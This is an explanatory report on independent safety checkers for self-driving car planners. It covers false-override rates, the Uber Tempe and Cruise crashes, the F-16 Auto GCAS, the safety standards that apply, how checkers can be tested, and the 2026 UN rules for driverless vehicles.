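Running the two networks on different hardware is a well-established way to protect against physical failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept that failures from physical wear are independent, so duplicate hardware can improve reliability substantially. The same doesn't follow for design faults in software. However, in one of the patent's arrangements, PlanningNet and SafetyNet run on different processors but may share a memory, so a memory fault could affect both.

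The evidence for using different sensors is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor prevented between 54% and 76% of the crashes in every test, but it also used a different method from the planner, so it's unclear how much the lidar contributed. *Connected Dependability Cage* deliberately combines a different sensor with a different method. Its fallback groups lidar points into clusters and compares their size and shape with fixed limits for vehicles and pedestrians. A gap in training data can't affect this method, but a lidar fault could affect both it and any AI model that relies on the same lidar. Cheng and colleagues describe a radio signal from a traffic light that confirms the light's colour. Unlike another sensor on the car's roof, the signal still works when a lorry blocks the view.

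There is weaker evidence that networks of different capacity miss different hazards. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differ in size, structure and accuracy, yet they shared most of their errors. A smaller checker trained on the planner's data will probably fail in many of the same scenes.

NVIDIA's design relies most on training the two networks on different data and with opposite objectives, but these differences have the least direct evidence. In their taxiing-aircraft experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues measured a benefit from training on failures, but they did not compare their classifier with a second network trained to steer.

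The effect of training data alone is even harder to isolate. Ron and colleagues used models from several vendors, but they list overlapping training text as a possible reason for the shared failures. Driving data could overlap too. Two fleets recorded in sunny cities would both lack snow, even if they shared no recordings. SafetyNet's unsafe examples would help fill that gap only if some of them showed dangerous driving in snow.

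## What an override costs and whether the alternative is safer

A checker that catches most of the planner's mistakes can still make a car more dangerous, because every override carries a risk. If the car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may run into it. Milder overrides delay the car, as in the simulated tests of Level 5 SafetyNet, where the rule layer made the car passive more often. Engineers therefore need to know how many of a checker's overrides are necessary, and whether the fallback is safer than the plan it replaces.

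### How many overrides are necessary

If a checker evaluates the plan ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, wrongly rejecting even one safe plan in 10,000 produces 3.6 false overrides an hour.

Suppose also that the planner produces an unsafe plan once in 1,000 hours, and that the checker catches 99% of these. In 1,000 hours, the checker makes 3,600 false overrides and, on average, 0.99 necessary ones, so about 1 override in 3,600 is necessary.

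Most overrides are unjustified because the planner is rarely unsafe to begin with, so the base rate is low. Raising the checker's catch rate from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference. For half of all overrides to be justified, the checker could wrongly reject only about one safe plan in 36 million. A safer planner lowers the share of justified overrides further. If the planner were unsafe only once in 10,000 hours, about 1 override in 36,000 would be justified.

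Ten checks a second is plausible, though some planners are slower. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives a delay of 160–190 milliseconds from camera image to path for Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small driving model for use in cars. If the model finished each path before starting the next, it would produce five or six a second. A checker that ran once per path would then make about two false overrides an hour.

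Suppose every unsafe plan would cause a crash and every necessary override would prevent one. By these numbers, the checker would still do more harm than good if more than about one in 3,600 false overrides caused an equally serious crash.

### Thresholds, persistence and graded responses

The figure of 1 in 3,600 is based on independent checks, but successive checks are correlated. A shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one camera frame will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. If a false alarm lasts for ten checks on average, the 3.6 wrong rejections an hour form 0.36 episodes, or one every 2.8 hours. About 1 override in 365 is then justified.

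Engineers can reduce false overrides further by raising the hazard level that triggers an alarm, but the safety network would then miss more hazards. They can also have the arbiter override the plan only after several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing to the next check, a run of false alarms lasts ten checks on average, and 81% of runs last at least three. Requiring three alarms in a row would then reduce false overrides only from 0.36 to 0.29 an hour, because it filters out only the runs shorter than three checks.

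Waiting for two more checks also adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. NVIDIA's 100-millisecond limit for replanning would leave time for only one more check. The alarm for a real hazard can also switch on and off, so a rule that restarts its count whenever the alarm stops may respond late or never.

With a graded response, the arbiter can act on weak evidence without making an emergency stop. It might release the throttle at the first alarm, brake gently at the next and brake hard only if the alarm continues. Slowing from 20 to 18 metres per second shortens the braking distance from 26.7 to 21.6 metres, assuming a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared. If the alarm is false, the car has lost a little time and the driver behind has had more room to react. But a car that eases off at every faint alarm will drive slowly and irregularly.

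### The blocked swerve and the stand-off

A checker can also block the manoeuvre that would prevent a crash. Shirvani and colleagues describe a SafetyNet that has learned to limit cornering, because cornering too hard can make a car unstable. If an obstacle is too close for the car to stop, PlanningNet may plan a swerve around it that exceeds that limit.

If a pallet falls off a lorry 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car hits it at 10 metres per second even if it brakes immediately at 7.5 metres per second squared. To avoid the pallet, the car has to move 2 metres sideways within one second, which takes a sideways acceleration *a* of 4 metres per second squared (the distance is ½*at*²). A dry road normally allows this, but a checker that limits *a* to 3 metres per second squared lets the car move only 1.5 metres, so the car hits the pallet.

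Shirvani and colleagues respond that SafetyNet needs more information about the situation. It should assign a high hazard level to hitting the obstacle and allow the swerve if that is the least hazardous action. PlanningNet's intention signal could identify the swerve as deliberate, but SafetyNet would still have to compare it with the alternatives. This comparison is better than a fixed limit, but it makes SafetyNet more complicated and harder to verify.

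In a similar example from the inventors, SafetyNet learns not to exceed a speed limit but doesn't recognise where the restricted zone ends, so it may hold the car at a dangerously low speed.

The other problem is the "classical duplex standoff", in which two parts of a system disagree and the best course is uncertain. If PlanningNet proposes a swerve and SafetyNet rejects it, the arbiter can't determine from the disagreement alone which network is wrong. With 1 override in 365 justified, PlanningNet is right in more than 99% of disagreements, but an arbiter that always followed it would make SafetyNet useless.

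SafetyNet's short corrections would end a deadlock between the two networks without determining which one is right. The inventors therefore want to train SafetyNet to swerve within the car's physical limits when there is a hazard, and to avoid abrupt movements when there is none.

### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber's precautions against false alarms affected the car's response.

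The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

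Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for a second, in which a car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres. During that second the software could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

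After the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB identified her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

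Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The speeds in the NTSB's report imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. If the car had braked at once under Uber's jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, it would still have reached her position at 30 to 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have reached her position at a little over 20 mph. These estimates ignore any brake lag and the extra time she would have had to move clear. They suggest that the late recognition mattered more than the delay. Uber's simulation of its revised software supports this, because the new version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

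The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a separate checker, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to move out of its path. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. Even so, the results suggest Volvo's braking would have had a good chance of saving her.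 They don't show how often it would have braked unnecessarily during Uber's tests.

Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it couldn't prevent. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on during self-driving. Uber's radars used a different frequency from Volvo's, and a rule determined which system's braking command had priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

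Production cars could provide better evidence on false emergency braking, but counting activations isn't enough. In its approval submission, Tesla reports fewer activations when its network drives than when people do. That could mean fewer dangerous situations, fewer false alarms or both. To find the false override rate, engineers would have to review each activation and judge whether a collision would have followed without it.

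### The Cruise car that moved again

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi's fallback, pulling over, caused further injury. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact sent her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. According to the reconstruction in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), it began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

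The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option available.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay still based on features of the collision, such as its severity and which part of the car was involved. It mistook this collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the software had also misjudged the woman's location and the car's own position.

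Pulling over may be sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary car can block traffic or get hit again. The software applied that response to the wrong situation. A fallback needs accurate information about the scene, just as the original plan does, and a collision can make that information worse. Here, the body of the car hid much of the woman from the lidar sensors.

One of the taxi's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and a front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The car stopped in response to the wheel slip 8.8 seconds after the impact, although its software never recognised that a person was trapped. Without that response, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

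Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again, because it had recent evidence that it had probably hit someone. Waiting for approval would have blocked a lane for longer, and Cruise's cars had already caused disputes with the city by obstructing traffic and emergency vehicles. But in this case, the harm from waiting was small compared with the danger of moving.

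Cruise updated the software and said the new version would have stayed still in the same situation. It estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, warned in its recall notice that further movement after a crash could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

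### Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an automatic override with a strong record, takes control if the pilot doesn't pull up in time. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident.

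According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile generated from stored elevation data. If the predicted path meets the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

The developers gave avoiding unnecessary activations priority over saving the aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, and Air Combat Command lists activating only when required ahead of preventing collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unnecessary climb could disrupt a mission or cause an accident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the development team found that earlier safety systems had not changed the accident rate, and concluded that a successful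 system had to be "nuisance free" and able to take control by itself.

The timing of the override makes this possible. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* explains that, with accurate terrain data and a good model of the aircraft, the system can wait until a human would no longer have time to react. It usually needs control for a second or less. Waiting this long avoids false activations because most pilots flying towards the ground pull up before then.

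Auto GCAS waits only while a recovery is still possible, whereas Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency, whether or not the car would still have room to stop.

Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the system made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a 2010 test project. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins to protect the aircraft in more situations and reduce nuisance activations. Lyons, Ho and colleagues list "nuisance budget" as a keyword in their study of test pilots' trust in the system.

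The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* projects that Auto GCAS and a related system for avoiding mid-air collisions will save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years. Both organisations helped develop Auto GCAS, and their figures don't show how often it activates unnecessarily. Still, the aircraft already saved are good evidence that automatic overrides can work outside a simulator.

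Cars can copy only part of this design. The ground doesn't move, so engineers can map it in advance, and an aircraft can usually avoid it by climbing into empty air. On a city street, obstacles move, and braking may cause a rear-end collision. A car's checker therefore identifies danger less reliably, and its fallback is less safe.

### Comparing the harm of each choice

The arbiter should override a plan only when the expected harm under the fallback is lower than the expected harm under the plan. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is unsafe, given the alarm and everything else the car has detected. Let *L* be the average harm if the car follows an unsafe plan, and assume that following a safe plan causes none. The fallback causes an average harm of *F*ᵤ if the plan was unsafe and *F*ₛ if it was safe. The override is justified if

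*pF*ᵤ + (1 − *p*)*F*ₛ < *pL*.

Suppose an unsafe plan causes 100 units of harm. Hard braking reduces this to 10 units, but when the plan was safe, it causes 1 unit on average because of the risk of a rear-end collision. Gentle slowing reduces the harm of an unsafe plan only to 60 units, but causes 0.02 units on average when the plan was safe. The table gives the expected harm of each choice using these invented values.

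| Chance that the plan is unsafe | Follow the plan | Slow gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,600 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 20 | 5.00 | 3.02 | 1.45 |

With these values, the car should start slowing when the probability that an alarm is justified reaches about 0.05%, and start braking hard at about 1.9%. It should therefore continue if only 1 alarm in 3,600 is justified, slow gently at 1 in 365, and brake hard at 1 in 20. This makes a graded response better than a single threshold. The right thresholds depend on the fallback as well as the checker. If a lorry is following closely, *F*ₛ rises for hard braking, so the threshold for braking hard should be higher.

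By this standard, Uber's software was wrong to base its decision on whether braking could prevent the collision, because braking that only reduces the impact speed also reduces the expected harm. The NTSB found that this part of the design had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Cruise's case is harder because the software was wrong about the situation in which it had to compare the choices. The arbiter can allow for such errors by considering other explanations of what has happened. Suppose pulling over prevents 0.1 units of harm from a blocked lane if nobody is under the car, but adds 50 units if someone is. Staying still is then better if the probability that someone is under the car is above about 0.2%. The probability is much higher than that when a car has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian who was directly in front of it.

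## How the checker itself can be shown to work

An arbiter can weigh an alarm correctly only if engineers know how often the checker's alarms are justified and how many hazards it misses. The evidence comes partly from how engineers built the checker and partly from how it performs.

### Integrity levels

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard that NVIDIA's patent refers to, is mainly about how engineers build a system. They first grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver or anyone else could still prevent the harm. Together, the grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level below A is QM, for "quality management", which requires only ordinary quality control.

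Werling and colleagues give the example of a vehicle stopped partly across the lane, which they assume a car meets once every 50 hours. The injuries could be fatal and nobody is likely to prevent the crash, but the situation is fairly rare, so the hazard is rated ASIL B. If the situation arose on almost every drive, the rating would be ASIL D.

A higher ASIL requires more rigorous design, review and testing. For hardware, it also sets a limit on random failures, which is about one per 100 million hours at ASIL D. Software has no equivalent limit because there is no broadly accepted way to measure its reliability statistically. An ASIL D rating would therefore show how carefully engineers had built the checker, but not how many hazards it misses.

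The levels are easiest to apply when a human driver is watching the road. If a lane-keeping system suddenly wrenches the wheel, even a driver with both hands on it can't react in time, so preventing this is an ASIL D requirement. A simple limit on steering force is enough to do so, without cameras. The driver can correct a slower drift. When nobody is watching, the car also has to detect the drift, which a force limit can't do.

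### Splitting a safety goal

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between two parts of a system and build each to a lower level, provided the parts are sufficiently independent and each satisfies the original requirement by itself. Two ASIL B parts can together meet an ASIL D requirement. Engineers may also build one part to ASIL D and the other only to QM. This second split could suit a checked planner if it meets those conditions, because all the extra rigour would go into the checker.

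Shirvani and colleagues propose this split of an ASIL D goal:

*do not cause an accident = drive the car + avoid accidents.*

PlanningNet drives the car and SafetyNet avoids accidents. This division of work is sensible, but PlanningNet can't meet the goal by itself, since a network can drive well for months and then hit a cyclist. SafetyNet comes closer. If it rejected every dangerous plan and a safe fallback were always available, the car would not cause an accident however badly PlanningNet drove. Railway interlocking, which the inventors compare to an ASIL split, works this way. However, SafetyNet will miss some hazards, so it can't meet the goal by itself either.

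BMW had the same difficulty with its three sensor channels. At least two must fail before the car misses an obstacle, so Werling and colleagues think engineers could in principle build each channel to a lower safety level. But no channel detects every obstacle, so none meets the requirement alone. They conclude that under ISO 26262 each channel must keep its original level. By the same reasoning, PlanningNet and SafetyNet would both have to meet ASIL D, and the patent's split would save no development effort.

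Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard. They suggest a revised version could let engineers calculate how software faults and performance limits interact. NVIDIA's split might then be acceptable, but only with figures for how often both networks miss the same hazard.

### Faults and insufficient performance

If a memory error freezes SafetyNet's hazard level at 0.1, the checker has a fault, and ISO 26262 applies. But SafetyNet could also work as designed and still give a hazard level of 0.1 to a lane change into a cyclist at dusk. ISO 21448 covers this kind of insufficient performance, where there is no fault to repair.

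The distinction matters because ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. Werling and colleagues point out that no current perception system always does this, and thorough testing will always reveal exceptions. ISO 21448 allows for such exceptions and focuses on the situations that cause them, on repeated improvement and on monitoring after release. It also recommends deriving each component's performance target from the acceptable risk for the whole car, although Werling and colleagues find it vague about how.

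They show one way to do it for the partly blocked lane. They allow one fatal crash per billion hours in this situation, which arises every 50 hours. If the car fails to react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. Let *q* be the probability that the car fails to react. Then

*(1/50) × q × (1/10) = 1/1,000,000,000,*

so *q* is 5 in 10 million. The numbers are illustrative, but the same method gives a target for a checker. If the planner alone failed to react once in 1,000 such situations, the checker could miss at most 1 in 2,000 of those failures, assuming that the fallback always worked.

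### Standards for learned components and monitors

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. It focuses less on the program code and more on the training data and the tools that process it. BMW followed it when training its sensor channels, and checked those tools for errors as part of the process. For a safety network, engineers would need to document where the unsafe examples came from, who labelled them and which dangers they leave out. But ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the network already has a target error rate, and according to Werling and colleagues, its methods don't become stricter at higher integrity levels.

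*Connected Dependability Cage* points out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both assume a complete written specification, which camera-based perception lacks. The paper adds that the industry has no standard procedure for arguing that a learned perception system is safe.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. For learned components, it must include a justification of the training data and testing. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a checker or set a maximum miss rate, but a developer whose safety case relied on a checker would have to show why it can be trusted.

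The aviation standard ASTM F3269 is closer to the planner-and-checker design. It applies run-time assurance to aircraft functions, which can include neural networks, that are too complex to certify by the usual methods. It uses essentially the Simplex architecture, with a monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Engineers must assure all three to the level that the hazard requires, and the monitor must act early enough for the recovery to succeed. A short braking rule could meet these requirements much more easily than a trained checker such as NVIDIA SafetyNet.

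### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a checker misses fewer than 1 hazard in 1,000. The number of tests follows from three steps:

1. Assume that the claim is false, so the checker misses at least 1 hazard in 1,000. Its chance of catching any one hazard is then at most 0.999.
2. Its chance of catching *n* independent hazards in a row is at most 0.999ⁿ.
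3. For this chance to be no more than 5%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is 2,995 when rounded up.

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 hazard encounters without a miss, which is about three divided by the target rate. One miss raises the required number to about 4,740, and two misses raise it to about 6,290.

An encounter counts only if the planner has produced an unsafe plan. If that happens once in 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 encounters takes 3 million hours of driving, or 300 days for 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If it happens once in 10,000 hours, the same fleet would need more than eight years. Retraining the planner could also make the earlier encounters out of date.

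The method of estimation matters too. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as

*(failures + 1) / (trials + 2).*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the average of the plausible failure rates is about 1 in 1,000. On the same assumptions, there is only a 63% chance that the true rate is below that. A developer who reports this average needs about a third as many trials to support the same failure rate as one who reports a 95% limit. Even with the average, demonstrating BMW's target for the partly blocked lane would take 2 million encounters, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving. Werling and colleagues consider that infeasible on the road or on a test track, so they test the sensor channels separately.

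The calculation also assumes that the test hazards are representative. In the earlier example of low sun behind a cyclist, each network missed about 1 hazard in 1,000 overall, but nearly all the misses came from the hardest 1% of scenes. That checker would have about a 5% chance of passing a representative test of 2,995 hazards. If the test left out those scenes, the chance would rise to 74%.

False overrides are much easier to measure because ordinary driving provides the data. After about 3,000 hours of driving without a false override, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

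### Testing a checker

Scenario tests cover known hazards well, but engineers have to vary the conditions together. Werling and colleagues give an invented example with four conditions, each with two settings. One condition makes a large difference, but only when another is at its high setting. Changing one condition at a time missed this effect in 100 tests, while running all 16 combinations six times each found it in 96. Similarly, low sun might not affect a checker on a dry road but blind it on a wet one.

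The simulated car should also respond to the override, because replaying a recording can show that a checker raised an alarm, but not that braking would have helped. Guan and colleagues similarly warn that comparing planned paths with recorded ones gives limited evidence of safety.

Engineers can produce thousands more encounters by corrupting good plans. They might shift a path one metre towards a cyclist, or delete the cyclist from the planner's list of objects. If the checker uses the same list, they must delete the cyclist there too, or the test will hide a common-cause failure. Injected errors may be easier to recognise than a planner's real mistakes, so catching 3,000 of them does not show that the checker would catch real ones.

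BMW's method makes the errors more realistic by basing them on measurements of its sensors. In an example with invented numbers and 100,000 simulated encounters, the partly blocked lane alone caused severe or fatal injuries at about seven times the total rate for human drivers. The main cause was speed, because a faster car detected the vehicle later and took longer to stop. Much of the detection delay came from requiring repeated detections, a requirement the engineers had to keep to prevent false braking. They instead limited how much faster the car could drive than traffic in the next lane. The example shows that testing a checker can lead engineers to change the planner's limits rather than the checker.

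In silent running, the checker works in a car on the road but can't control it. If a human is driving, it can check the human's path, and engineers can review each alarm. This is a safe way to estimate false overrides. It provides much less evidence about missed hazards, because people rarely drive dangerously and don't make the same mistakes as a planner. The checker could check the planner's unused plans instead, but engineers would have to simulate the outcomes because the car wouldn't carry out those plans.

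Formal verification can cover every input within a given range. Take a tiny network that calculates a hazard score from the closing speed *c*, in metres per second, and the gap *d*, in metres:

*score = max(0, 0.5 + 0.1c − 0.05d).*

If *c* is between 5 and 6 and *d* is between 4 and 8, the lowest possible score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. This is above the alarm threshold of 0.5, which proves that the network raises the alarm for every combination in that range, including untested ones.

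Larger networks combine many units of this kind. Each unit is either active or held at zero, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification software has to rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs. A safety network that uses a short summary of the scene might be small enough for such proofs, but the proofs would not show that the summary included the cyclist. For a network that uses camera images, engineers would first have to define every image that contains a cyclist at risk.

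Road statistics include real traffic and real planner errors, but they take a long time to collect. *Connected Dependability Cage* cites an estimate that validating a motorway driving system could take 6.62 billion kilometres of driving. Road statistics, like Waymo's crash figures, also reflect the performance of the whole car, not just the checker. To isolate the checker's effect, engineers could simulate each situation in which it overrode the planner, but with the checker turned off, and count the crashes it had prevented.

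Monitoring can still reveal problems that the tests missed. Werling and colleagues describe a team that reviews every emergency stop and similar fallback manoeuvre across the fleet. If incidents cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there.

### The rules in late 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their testing tools are credible, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data. According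 to the same article, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, although countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

The rules come in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, including those in the EU, and a parallel global technical regulation is for those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to implement the technical regulation through its own rulemaking, so UN adoption alone doesn't bind US manufacturers.

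Neither form appears to require an independent on-board checker. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a June amendment to the technical regulation lists fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and removal of automated functions as possible ways for a system to respond to failures. A separate checker would be one way to provide diversity, but the wording seems to leave the choice to the manufacturer. The amendment also requires manufacturers to document the limits of their simulation tools, which would affect any evidence based on injected errors.

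According to a report of the March session, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests. This lets developers use a learned checker, but leaves regulators with no common miss rate to enforce. More detailed guidance on AI may take a while, since GlobalAutoRegs lists a UN reference document on it for June 2027.

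The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They combine an audit of the safety concept with tests and reporting, and appear to leave the software's structure to the manufacturer. In the US, the long-standing federal safety standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. The closest thing to a compulsory checker is automatic emergency braking. The EU requires it in new cars, and the US adopted a rule in 2024 to require it. These rules were written with human drivers in mind and don't require a second system to check a self-driving planner.

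### What developers publish

NVIDIA groups its safety work under Halos, a programme it announced in March 2025. Halos covers chips, software, development tools and safety research, and includes what NVIDIA calls an algorithmic safety layer. It also has a laboratory that inspects other companies' systems built on NVIDIA's platform. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory to inspect against standards that include ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The accreditation is evidence that the laboratory is competent to do these inspections, but it isn't a measure of how many hazards a particular checker misses.

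BMW has published an unusually detailed method, but Werling and colleagues warn that they sacrificed some realism in their examples, particularly in the numbers. They report that the system was performing within expected norms on the road but give no figures. Waymo's descriptions of its validation layer and NVIDIA's accounts of the evaluator in the Mercedes-Benz CLA also omit miss and false override rates.

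The more useful figures come from research systems such as Redoubt. The new UN rules require manufacturers to report on performance after release, so authorities may learn more about commercial checkers than the public does. How each manufacturer builds its safety case will probably determine whether those reports separate the checker's errors from the planner's.
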